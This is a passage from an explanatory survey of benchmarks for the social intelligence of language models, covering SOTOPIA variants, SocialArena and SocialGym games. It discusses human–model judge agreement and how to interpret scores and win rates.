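| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.44 | 59.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.52 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 76.3% |
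| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |

Every model except Qwen3-8B got a goal rating between 9.1 and 9.8, but their verified success ranged from 50% to 82.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash but failed the checks nearly three times as often. Of the conversations with a goal rating of at least 8, 36% failed the checks. On tasks like these, the rating no longer separates good models, and conversations that end in a useless plan often get a high one.

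The verified scores also have problems. The partner was always Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the 13 models, and the two players' records had to match, so some failures must be the partner's fault, and it's hard to say how high a perfect player could score. A conversation also fails if formatting text meant for the record appears in the dialogue, which is not quite a social mistake. The top two models are too close to rank, since a score based on 240 tasks has a margin of error of about five points.

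The method also works only where a program can check whether the outcome is good. It suits splitting a bill or booking a room, but such a check would be much harder to write for comforting a friend.

### More characters and more goals

In SOTOPIA, players come in pairs and have one goal each. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) allows more characters in a scene and gives each several goals. Its scenes come from film and television scripts. GPT-4o extracted what each character wanted and removed details that might reveal the source, and graduate students checked the results. This produced 245 templates, and Mou and colleagues used five different sets of invented characters for each, making 1,225 scenarios. Models could name the original script at most 7% of the time, so the source seems to have been hidden successfully.

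After a conversation of up to 15 turns, Mou and colleagues ask each player whether it achieved its goals. They also ask the other players and three outside model judges whether that player did. The answers can differ a lot. When Llama 2 7B played all the characters, 83% of goals were achieved according to the characters who held them, 63% according to the other characters, and 56% according to the majority of the judges.

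The judges scored GPT-4o highest, at 88.4%, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B nearly matched it at 88.1%. Models did best on goals about relationships and cooperation and worst on competition and resolving conflicts, where they were also most likely to overrate themselves. As in SOTOPIA, all models did worse with weaker partners.

AgentSense also tests whether players pick up the other characters' private information, using multiple-choice questions after the conversation. GPT-4o got 77% right. Before the conversation, it got 62% right on a sample of 100 questions from the background description alone, where random guessing would get 25%. The conversation seems to have added only about 15 points, so most of GPT-4o's score does not seem to reflect skill at reading people in conversation. Llama 2 7B gained nothing from the conversation (35% before and 33% after).

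### Forty conversations with the same person

The characters in both of these tests have no earlier conversations to remember. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had the same pair of characters go through 40 episodes in a row. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 with two kinds of memory. In the first, the models received the full record of every earlier episode. In the second, they received a 200- to 300-word summary of each episode, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what they had learned about the other character.

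With the full record, every model got worse at achieving its goals as the episodes went on, and GPT-4o declined the most. Models confused their current goals with old ones, and sometimes confused themselves with the other character. Believability also fell, though the scoring makes the drop look larger than it was. Goel and Zhu took off five points for each fault on a checklist of eight, such as repeating sentences or lingering after the goal was settled, so two faults reduced any score to zero.

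With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the top of the scale throughout. They may not have been using their memories, though, because most episodes could be played well without them. So Goel and Zhu wrote five more scenarios that build on earlier ones, such as a second road trip with a friend who had avoided driving on the first. On these, the models' goal scores fell to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people's stayed high.

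People used what they remembered in inventive ways. One had to borrow $3,000 from a friend, who usually lent about $500 in this scenario. The player remembered that the friend was a graphic designer with a lot of drawings to finish, offered to help with them for a share of the earnings, and got $2,000.

Goel and Zhu conclude that the models are poor at using their memories, but in their control test GPT-4o scored 5.9 on the five scenarios with no memory and 6.9 with summaries, so the summaries did help. Some of the drop from near-perfect scores may reflect harder goals, such as getting a friend on the opposing team to give away a trivia answer. Nobody tested people without access to the memories, so we don't know how much of their success depended on remembering. The models are also from 2024, and developers have worked a great deal on handling long texts since then.

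### Replying to real messages

All these tests use invented conversations. *SI-Bench* instead uses 2,221 real Chinese conversations from a social networking app. Each one stops at an awkward moment, such as when the other person has just been sarcastic, turned down an invitation or questioned the user's sincerity, and the model has to write the next message. The language is far more natural than in the other tests, but the test is static because nobody answers the model's reply.

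Three graduate students marked eight models' replies to 312 of the conversations, giving 0, 5 or 10 points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 5.94, compared with 6.40 for the human expert. GPT-4o was near the bottom, at 4.54. Gemini was better than the expert at identifying the other person's motive, scoring 8.04 to the expert's 5.68.

The "human expert" compared with the eight models was a single graduate student with a background in psychology. The student's analyses were shorter than the models', and full marks require an analysis that goes beyond the obvious, so a brief, correct one such as "she's annoyed" gets 5.

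The scoring also reflects a particular view of social skill. A fluent, tactful reply that keeps the relationship intact earns 5 points if it is passive or defensive, and has to steer the conversation and show "personal charisma" to earn 10. That standard may suit a dating app, but in many friendships it could be wiser to let the other person lead.

The benchmark's developers also report that explicit reasoning makes replies worse. Annotators more often preferred replies written without a step-by-step analysis, both for every model and for the human expert. But three of the eight models, including GPT-4o, received higher average marks with the analysis. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how current ones would reply.

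### Is a model a fair stand-in for a person?

Nearly all the scores in this section come from conversations between models. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes the two usual setups for SOTOPIA, in which a model is paired either with itself or with GPT-4o. A model paired with itself can raise its score by becoming easier to persuade, because it also does the persuading. Using GPT-4o as a fixed partner avoids this but rewards whatever happens to work on GPT-4o.

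Having a single model write both sides of the conversation makes for an even worse test. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) ran SOTOPIA's scenarios this way and compared the results with those of separate players who couldn't see each other's goals. The single model achieved clearly higher goal scores with both models tested, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. It reached a deal in 94% of bargaining conversations, compared with 30% for separate players. When the characters had to find a mutual friend, the single model already had the answer and simply made one character "guess" it, on average about 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate players.

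Knowing the other side's secrets explains only part of this. Zhou, Su and colleagues also tested separate players who could read each other's goals. These players did about as well as the single author at finding the mutual friend, but much worse at bargaining. An author writing both sides of a negotiation apparently steers it toward a good outcome, regardless of what the characters want.

Another model can also easily learn this habit through training. After training on the single author's conversations, GPT-3.5 made a deal 93% of the time when it controlled only one player. Its goal scores in bargaining rose, but it had probably learned to agree rather than to negotiate, since it barely improved at finding mutual friends, where agreeing doesn't help.

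More recent models are still too agreeable. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) took 300 extracts from real meetings and debates, had models write the next 30 turns for all the speakers, and compared the results with what people had actually said. A model judge rated the real conversations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for cooperation. Conversations written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 with ordinary instructions scored between 8.2 and 9.9. The simulated speakers hardly ever dodged questions, wandered off the subject or left others unsure what they meant, as real people do.

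Kamoi and colleagues didn't find a good remedy. When they listed the missing behaviours and told the models to include them as often as people do, GPT-4.1 overused them so much that its ratings fell to 1.3, at least when it wrote one turn at a time. Training GPT-4.1 on real conversations made both ratings almost the same as people's, but the trained model achieved this largely by repeating itself. In one meeting it wrote, the participants say "Exactly", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay" to each other in turn.

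One model wrote every part in these professional meetings, so the figures may not carry over to two separate players bargaining over a chair. But they are consistent with the bargaining results. *Position*, a paper on the limits of social simulation, adds that models tend to behave like an "average persona". If so, a benchmark with 40 different characters may offer much less variety than its profiles suggest, and a player could do well without ever meeting anyone stubborn, distracted or rude.

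That would make the scores too high. Weak partners can also make them too low, as when Llama 2 didn't mention its friends, and the two errors won't cancel exactly. The only direct evidence here is from SOTOPIA-hard, where people scored 5.95 on goals with GPT-4 as their partner and 6.15 with another person. This suggests that GPT-4 was not a much easier or harder partner than a human, at least for people on those 20 tasks. But with so few episodes, the comparison could have missed a difference of a whole point in either direction. Running the same tasks with today's models, half of them with human partners, would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out.

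## How far human raters and model judges agree

Model judges gave most of the scores for role-played conversations, and researchers usually defend those scores by comparing them with human raters' scores. The comparison means little if human raters disagree with one another, so this section starts with agreement among them.

### Two people reading the same conversation

To check GPT-4's marks in SOTOPIA, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to rate 222 episodes on the benchmark's seven dimensions, with two workers per episode. Only 43 of 235 applicants passed the entry test, which compared their ratings with the researchers' own. The agreement measure was Randolph's kappa:

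kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of categories. Unlike Cohen's kappa, Randolph's version assumes that someone guessing would pick every category equally often.

The result was 0.503, which is moderate. The workers used 11-point scales, but Zhou and colleagues merged the points into five equal bins before calculating kappa, so k is 5 and the raw agreement is 0.503 × 0.8 + 0.2, or about 60%. In other words, two people put a player in the same fifth of the scale three times out of five. (The paper's appendix also gives a "pairwise agreement" of 85%, which would imply a kappa of 0.81. It doesn't explain the figure, and no single definition seems to fit it across the dimensions.)

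The 0.503 is an average of seven very different numbers:

| Dimension | Kappa between people | GPT-4's correlation with people (models playing) | GPT-4's correlation with people (people playing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefit | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge gained | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
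| Following social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.95 | 0.22 | not reported |

The raters agreed most on secrets, probably because players rarely leaked one. If two people each put a random 98% of players in the top bin without reading anything, they would agree 96% of the time. Their Randolph's kappa would be 0.95, while their Cohen's kappa would be zero. Average agreement on the five dimensions other than secrets and social rules is only 0.37.

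*VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark about social norms in television shows, uses Randolph's kappa because the usual coefficients are unreliable when one label is much more common than the others. But no formula can show whether raters would recognise a leak if they almost never see one. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated social life, found so few violations of social rules that it calls the agreement coefficients for that dimension uninformative.

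The low values also understate how closely human raters agree. On the relationship scale, scores of 1 and 2 can fall into different bins, which kappa counts as complete disagreement.

### How GPT-4 compared with people

GPT-4's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on goals (0.71) and most weakly on secrets (0.22). Leaks are rare, so nearly all the scores for secrets are zero, and the correlation there depends on a handful of episodes.

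When people were playing, the correlation was lower on four of the six dimensions that have figures both with and without human players. On goals, the judge did at least as well with human players. The figures for human players come from only 42 episodes, all on the hard tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain.

A correlation doesn't measure leniency, because a judge who scored every player two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. Most of GPT-4's scores were close to people's, but the rest were more often too high than too low. On secrets and social rules, GPT-4 often scored a player above the range that people gave. Giving it a description of each part of the scale didn't help.

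In SOTOPIA, GPT-4's scores exceeded human ratings most for the weakest players. For believability, people gave Llama 2 an average of 4.3 out of 10, while GPT-4 gave it 8.1. For GPT-4's own conversations, people gave 7.6 and GPT-4 gave 9.3. Averaged over all seven dimensions, GPT-4 rated itself 0.8 points above Llama 2, while people rated it 1.3 points above. The comparison is rough, since people rated only a sample of the episodes, but it suggests that GPT-4 did not get the top score by favouring itself. The bigger problem is that its scores understate the gap between good and bad players.

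Human ratings also mostly support the finding that people beat GPT-4 on the hard tasks. For achieving their goals, raters gave GPT-4 5.25 out of 10, people playing with GPT-4 6.53, and people playing with each other 6.05. Only the difference between GPT-4 and people playing with it was statistically significant.

### How SocialArena works

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only human raters. Recruiting and training them cost $132,400, or about $7.50 per vote.

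The SocialArena benchmark has 5,702 scenarios. To make each one, a program randomly picks an option for each of six features: whether a user takes part, how many characters there are, how they are related, whether their interests conflict, what need is at stake and how formal the occasion is. A language model turns the combination into a scene, using keywords from a chapter of an old book for variety. Automatic filters and human reviewers then remove scenes with serious crimes, trivial disputes or conflicts in which one side is obviously right.

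In one scenario, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised a lot of money, while Jamie is still at their old employer, where people are losing their jobs. Jamie mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at 2 a.m., and Alex speaks next.

Two anonymous models each write Alex's private thoughts about what the two men feel, want, know or believe, then Alex's reply of one to three sentences. The test is static because Jamie never answers, although the models write a reply rather than choosing from a list.

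At least three annotators then compare the two responses. They mark one as better, both as good or both as poor, and explain their choice in writing. Wang and colleagues use the majority label and discard the comparison if three annotators choose three different labels. They collected 17,676 votes in total.

Fifteen models received Elo ratings based on 50 to 80 comparisons per pair. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranked highest, with similar ratings, and Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B ranked lowest. Much stronger models have come out since, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

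Some models ranked well below others they match in science and coding. GLM-5, for example, was far behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely separate from problem-solving, but they cite only two pairs of models, which is weak evidence. They have better evidence that rankings differ between kinds of situation. Within each of several kinds, including friendships and family scenes, the models ranked similarly on random halves of the data, but the rankings for different kinds often didn't match.

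Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned what the character did rather than how well he understood the situation, and most of the comments were complaints. This fits *SI-Bench*'s finding that models analyse a conversation better than they reply to it.

### How well SocialArena's annotators agreed

All three annotators chose the same label for 39.2% of comparisons, exactly two chose the same label for 52.5%, and all three differed for 8.3%. A random pair of annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time (0.392 + 0.525/3), since only one of the three pairs matches when two annotators agree and the third differs. With four labels, Randolph's kappa is 0.42.

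Wang and colleagues describe this as highly consistent, because people guessing among four labels would all agree only 6% of the time. But the annotators chose the first response in 39% of votes and the second in 44%, leaving 17% for the two kinds of tie. People guessing at those rates would all agree about 14% of the time, and a kappa based on those rates is about 0.32. The annotators clearly agreed more often than chance would predict, but they were about as divided as SOTOPIA's.

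### Four model judges on SocialArena

Three experts labelled a sample of comparisons and checked one another's work, producing 152 items. To test model judges, Wang and colleagues compared these labels with those of a randomly chosen annotator and four models from around the start of 2026.

| Judge | Same label as experts | Kappa if labels are equally likely | Same reason as experts |
|---|---|---|---|
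| One human annotator | 83.55% | 0.78 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 0.26 | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 0.26 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 0.24 | 25% |

With 152 items, the margin of error is about six percentage points for people and eight for each model. The corresponding ranges for kappa are 0.70 to 0.86 for people and 0.15 to 0.36 for a typical model. The differences among the four models could be due to chance, but the gap between the models and people is far too large for that.

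The models probably did even worse than a kappa of 0.25 suggests. If the experts chose each label as often as the annotators did, a judge that always answered "the second response is better" would be right about 44% of the time, which is as good as any of the four models. Adjusting for the uneven use of labels lowers the models' kappa to about 0.13, while the human figure only falls to about 0.74.

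The human score may overstate how well people agree with the experts, however. If two annotators each independently match the experts 84% of the time, they should match each other at least 70% of the time. Across the whole benchmark they agreed only 57% of the time, or 62% excluding the discarded comparisons, so the 152 items may be easier than most. The annotators had also studied worked examples with experts' answers, so their score partly reflects training in this protocol. Neither point would fully explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

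### When the judge can see who won

*SocialGym*, a collection of games, used a model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, to read the transcripts and score every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. In 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results, the judge gave the higher score to the player with the better result 92.5% of the time, counting a tied score as half.

However, the transcripts include the outcome of the game, so the judge will almost certainly give a winning player a high mark for achieving the goal. When the researchers left out the goal dimension, agreement fell to 81.0%. Even this figure may be too high, because the transcripts still showed the result when the judge marked the other six dimensions, and people who know the result of a negotiation tend to find the winner's arguments more impressive. The researchers could test how well the judge assesses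 the play itself by cutting each transcript before the result and removing any running scores.

The comparisons were also easier because there were only two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%, and because the researchers left out players who tied. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, pairs of model judges gave the same verdict 66 to 76% of the time when ties counted, but 82 to 91% of the time when both had named a winner. If SocialArena's judges often called both replies good when the experts preferred one, they may be better at picking winners than 44% suggests.

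*SocialGym*'s players also ranged from a tiny model to GPT-5-mini, and the judge saw whole games. SocialArena's judges chose between two short replies, often from models of similar strength.

*SocialGym* and *SocialArena* differ most in what they count as correct. *SocialGym* uses the result under the rules, while *SocialArena* uses the opinion of trained people. A judge can be good at recognising who won Werewolf but bad at predicting which reply people would want Alex to give. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the 92.5% is not a reason to trust model judges on open-ended conversations.

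*SocialGym*'s judge also ranked the ten models in almost the same order as the game results, with a correlation of 0.98. Averages over many games are more reliable than single verdicts because random errors cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove a bias towards a particular model or style.

### Other comparisons with people

Some studies outside SocialArena find that model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Kamoi and colleagues asked five people to rate a sample of the simulated meetings and debates described earlier. The model judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for cooperation, comparable to the agreement among the five people.

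Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIAL CAPTION*, report even better results for model judges that rate descriptions of social scenes in videos. They sorted ratings into two classes and measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the proportion of the judge's positive ratings that people also gave and the proportion of people's positive ratings that the judge also gave. Pairs of people scored about 85 to 87%. On each of the 12 criteria, at least one of three model judges agreed with people more closely than that.

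A judge can easily get a high F1 score if most ratings are high, though. If people call 80% of the descriptions good, a judge that calls all of them good would get 89%. The judges that agreed best with people in this study gave very high ratings. One of them, InternVL3-8B, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's general descriptions an average of 30 out of 30, compared with 26 from people.

The model judges gave low scores to descriptions of the wrong video, so their scores did reflect the video's content. But they could still misjudge the difference between two models. Human raters gave GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2 almost the same score for general descriptions (22.9 and 23.1), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge, put GPT-4o nearly six points ahead. Mathur and colleagues recommend using the judges' scores only to compare models, and this example suggests that even those comparisons need care.

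A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three model judges rate how models answer users, such as how cautious or wordy they are. Across the 25 models, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average.

People's ratings contain noise that no judge could predict, which limits how closely a judge can match them. If a rating has reliability r, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with it is only √r. For wordiness, the reliability was 0.31, so the expected maximum was about 0.56, and the judges reached 0.53.

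Yet the model judges were apparently rating something slightly different. Their ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People seem to have minded unnecessary words more than length itself. Many researchers use several judges and check that they agree, but this wouldn't reveal biases that all the judges share, which are Contreras's concern.

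### Mistakes and differences in norms

Some disagreement between raters is noise, because they get tired, misread a line or hesitate between two labels. But raters may also disagree because they have different ideas about how people should behave, and so far that disagreement has counted as noise too.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to Jamie. In one, Alex offers to help him find a new job, and in the other, Alex only says that it sounds exhausting. Sixty people prefer the offer and 40 prefer the sympathy. Perhaps everybody finds the choice difficult and would pick the offer 60% of the time. Or perhaps people hold firm views, with 60 believing that friends should help and 40 believing that an unrequested offer would humiliate Jamie. In both cases, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so any agreement coefficient would be the same.

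Asking the same people again a month later could show whether their choice came from firm beliefs or was a toss-up. Nearly everyone would give the same answer as before if it came from firm beliefs, but each person would match their own earlier answer only 52% of the time if it was a toss-up.

Another way is to look for patterns in each person's ratings. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that differences between annotators recurred from item to item, which random mistakes wouldn't do. Researchers can see such patterns only if they record who gave each label. They also need to distinguish "no emotion" from no answer. One annotator in that study named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and the blanks looked like disagreement.

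Raters' own values can explain some of their disagreement. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 values, such as achievement or personal security, social media posts expressed. Their ratings correlated at only 0.20 on average. For eight of the values, how strongly a person held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Averaging the ratings of more than three or four people produced some consensus, so part of the disagreement was probably also noise.

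*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) discusses evidence that differences between raters may depend more on the individual than on broad groups such as nationality, age or politics. Culture can still matter, particularly for model judges. In *VideoNorms*, people corrected a model's descriptions of social norms in television shows and changed 18 to 26% of the entries for American shows and 42 to 53% for Chinese ones. A single model judge applies one set of norms to everybody, and *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites several studies in which models understated the variety of human opinion.

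### What happens to disputed items

SocialArena discards only the 8% of comparisons on which all three annotators differ. In many of these, the two replies are probably about equally good, as when one annotator prefers the first, another prefers the second and the third thinks both are good. Discarding such cases makes the models look slightly further apart than they are.

Taking the majority vote hides more disagreement than discarding comparisons does. In more than half of all comparisons, one of the three annotators was outvoted. These dissenting votes make up about a fifth of the votes on the comparisons that were kept, and they have no effect on the ratings.

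Wang and colleagues also settled some questions of principle in advance. Their guidelines told annotators not to reward a compromise that makes a character look weak and causes trouble later, and to be careful about sympathising with someone who has cheated or stolen. Many thoughtful people would disagree with one or the other of these rules. The researchers also removed an annotator's labels from a batch if their own experts approved fewer than 75% of a sample. This filters out careless work but can also exclude careful annotators who have different norms.

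Without these rules, annotators might answer different questions, and the results would be hard to interpret. But the rules also change what the benchmark measures. A high SocialArena rating shows that a model behaves in ways that trained annotators, following these guidelines, tend to prefer. Social intelligence also includes dealing with people who don't share one's norms, and a benchmark that discards disagreement or settles it by majority vote measures that part poorly. A model that always gave the majority's favourite reply would get a perfect score, even if it never noticed that Jamie was one of the people who would find that reply humiliating.

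Researchers can keep disagreements in the data instead of removing them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know if a social norm is universal or specific to a culture, publishes all three votes for each of its 3,323 norms. It marks the 85 norms with split votes and gives them partial labels, so a two-to-one vote counts as two-thirds. Splits are rare partly because the developers had already dropped any norm whose original label got fewer than two votes.

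SocialArena's raters disagree far more. Its researchers could ask a judge to predict how 100 people would divide between the two replies, then score the prediction against the real split, much as Cheng and colleagues did for everyday events. A judge that predicted a 60 to 40 split in favor of Alex's replies would then score better than one that was certain either way. This would require many more than three votes per comparison. At $7.50 a vote, 100 votes on each of the 152 test items would cost about $114,000.

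## Hidden-role and bargaining games scored by their rules

The rules of a game determine who won, so the disagreements between raters described above don't arise. But a win rate still needs interpreting, because a player can win for reasons that have little to do with social skill.

### One round of Werewolf

In the version that Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues describe in *Game Arena* (2026), eight players secretly receive these roles:

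| Role | Players | Team | Action at night | What the player knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 2 | Werewolves | Choose a victim together | Who the other Werewolf is |
| Seer | 1 | Village | Inspects one player | The role of each player inspected |
| Doctor | 1 | Village | Protects one player | Only their own role |
| Villager | 4 | Village | None | Only their own role |

In the morning, a moderator announces who died and what role they had. The survivors speak in turn, at most twice each, and then vote in turn. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game and reveals their role, but nobody leaves after a tie. Then the next night begins. The village wins once both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

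If the Doctor never saves anyone, the village loses after two wrong votes. The first night leaves two Werewolves and five others. A wrong vote reduces the others to four, the second night to three, and another wrong vote to two, which ends the game because they no longer outnumber the Werewolves.

Suppose the Seer inspects Omar on the first night and learns that he is a Werewolf. If she announces this, the village may vote him out, but she becomes the obvious target for the next night. Omar can also claim to be the real Seer and accuse her of lying. The others can't see her result, so they have to decide whom to believe. If she stays quiet and the Werewolves kill her anyway, the village never learns what she knew.

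### Early tests against bots and single opponents

Bailis and colleagues released Werewolf Arena in 2024. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes it as a unified framework for research on Werewolf. According to a comparison of earlier benchmarks in *SocialGym*, models played both sides, but mostly against others from the same family. Such matches show little about how a model would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

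An earlier benchmark used the game Avalon, in which three good players and two evil ones send teams on missions. An evil team member can secretly sabotage a mission, and evil wins if three missions fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hint at it carefully. If three missions succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is correct.

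In *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 played one seat and simple bots played the other four. The bots based their decisions only on how many players had sabotaged each mission. A language model wrote their side of the discussion, but the discussion did not affect their decisions.

As a Servant, an ordinary good player, GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games, while a bot in the same seat won 38.2%. Servants identified the other players' sides slightly more accurately when GPT-3.5 was playing (76.0% against 71.8%), so it seems to have had trouble acting on what it knew. It also couldn't have persuaded its teammates, because they ignored what it said.

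As the Assassin, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of its games, against 61.8% for a bot. It won only by naming Merlin, never by sabotaging missions, and a blind guess would name Merlin correctly a third of the time. Light and colleagues suspect that the language model speaking for the bots gave Merlin away. If so, GPT-3.5's score mostly reflected its opponents' leaks. The margin of error over 30 games is about 17 points, so its lead over the bot is little evidence that it played better.

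Playing against a single language model has the same drawback as using a fixed partner in SOTOPIA. MAgIC (2024) always used GPT-4 as the opponent, and LLMArena used GPT-3.5.

### How SocialGym compares models

The 22 games in *SocialGym* fall into five families. The researchers also added a scripted player that picks its moves at random, which provides a fixed point of comparison:

| Family | Games | Main challenge | Median model's lead over random play (Elo points) |
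|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Minority Game, Rock-Paper-Scissors | Predicting others' choices, mostly without talking | 10 |
| Economic | Public Goods, Centipede, Bargaining, Bohnanza | Sharing, trading and trusting | 99 |
| Bluffing | Liar's Dice, Skull, Coup, Sheriff of Nottingham | Lying about hidden dice, cards or goods | 32 |
| Hidden-role | Chameleon, Insider, Spyfall, Undercover, Resistance, Werewolves | Working out who is on which team | 205 |
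| Social strategy | Survivor, Dead Last | Forming alliances in the open | 121 |

The leads cover only the 18 competitive games. The other four (Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Public Goods and Centipede) reward cooperation or coordination, so the researchers reported them separately.

Ten models took part, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. None was a frontier model when the study came out, so the results don't show what the best models can do. In two-player and two-team games, each model played every other model six times, and the schedule balanced which side each model played. In free-for-all games, every seat went to a different model. The tournament had 4,588 games.

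The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model. It uses the same formula as Elo to turn rating differences into expected results, but fits the ratings to all the games at once. Ordinary Elo updates the ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. With only six games per pair of models, that would add a lot of noise.

GPT-5-mini came first overall with 1,122 points, followed by GPT-4o with 1,066. Qwen3-1.7B came last with 922. GPT-5-mini's 200-point lead over Qwen3-1.7B corresponds to winning about three games in four, which is a fairly small advantage for such different models. This may be because the typical model was hardly better than random play in the normal-form and bluffing games.

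### How the weakest model won three games

Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. It doesn't seem to have needed much social skill for any of these three games.

In Sheriff, merchants carry bags past a sheriff, who can inspect a bag or let it through. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Taking a bribe earned the sheriff slightly more gold on average than inspecting the bag (3.96 against 3.16), but a smuggler who got through gained about five gold relative to the sheriff. Because the player with the most gold wins, taking the bribe was usually a mistake. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bags that came with a bribe. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of them, but it also inspected 79% of the others, so it was probably inspecting most bags regardless of bribes.

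In Insider, a group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One player, the Insider, already knows the word and has to steer the others towards it without standing out. If the group finds the word, it votes on who the Insider is. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that only 16% got a yes, so the Insider usually had to say the word. One of the Qwen players then accused the Insider, the others copied the accusation word for word, and they caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which somebody found the word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so there was no clue to who had known it, and they caught the Insider only 26% of the time.

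The Minority Game rewards players who choose the less popular of two actions. No strategy does much better than choosing at random, so a high rank in this game may mean only that a model was hard to predict.

In one bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens in each of ten rounds. If a player refuses a proposal, neither gets any tokens that round. The player with more tokens at the end wins, so refusing an offer of three tokens is better than accepting it. Accepting would put the player four tokens further behind the opponent, who keeps seven, while refusing leaves the gap unchanged. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%.

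If the tokens were money, though, many people would take the three. That is bad play under the rules, which reward beating the other player rather than doing well. Somebody still has to choose what counts as success, as with an answer key.

### Playing both sides

In Resistance, a simpler version of Avalon without Merlin, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the Resistance side (1,296) but was only average as a Spy (1,076). Qwen2.5-3B was about as good a Spy (1,050) but had the lowest rating on the Resistance side (603), a difference that a single rating for the game would hide.

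GPT-5-mini did well in the Resistance partly because it often kept Spies off its teams. As leader, it proposed teams containing a Spy 43% of the time, compared with 79% for randomly chosen teams. Most of the open models were close to the random rate.

Some of the gaps in performance between roles come from the rules. When every player moves at random, the Chameleon side has an advantage of about 200 points in Chameleon, while neither side has an advantage in Resistance. The researchers therefore compared each model's gap with the gap under random play. By this comparison, the gaps in Resistance come from the models, but much of the Chameleon side's advantage comes from the rules.

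They also checked how often players voted for a hidden opponent:

| Player | Werewolves | Undercover | Spyfall | Chameleon | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 99% | 60% | 82% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 88% | 64% | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 72% | 51% | 24% | 48% |
| Gemma3-4B | 36% | 40% | 60% | 6% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 38% | 31% | 20% | 75% |
| Random vote | 39–43% | 33–44% | 36–39% | 25% | 25% |

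GPT-4o was the only model that did reliably better than chance in all six hidden-role games. In Resistance, the measure was how often a leader proposed a team without a Spy. In Werewolves, the four smallest models did no better than chance.

Qwen3-1.7B's 16% is far below chance, even though a player who understood nothing should do about as well as a random one. This may be partly because a vote for a dead player counted as wrong, while the random votes went only to living players. Qwen3-1.7B also voted for its own partner 36% of the time when it was a Werewolf, so it may have lost track of the game rather than been fooled.

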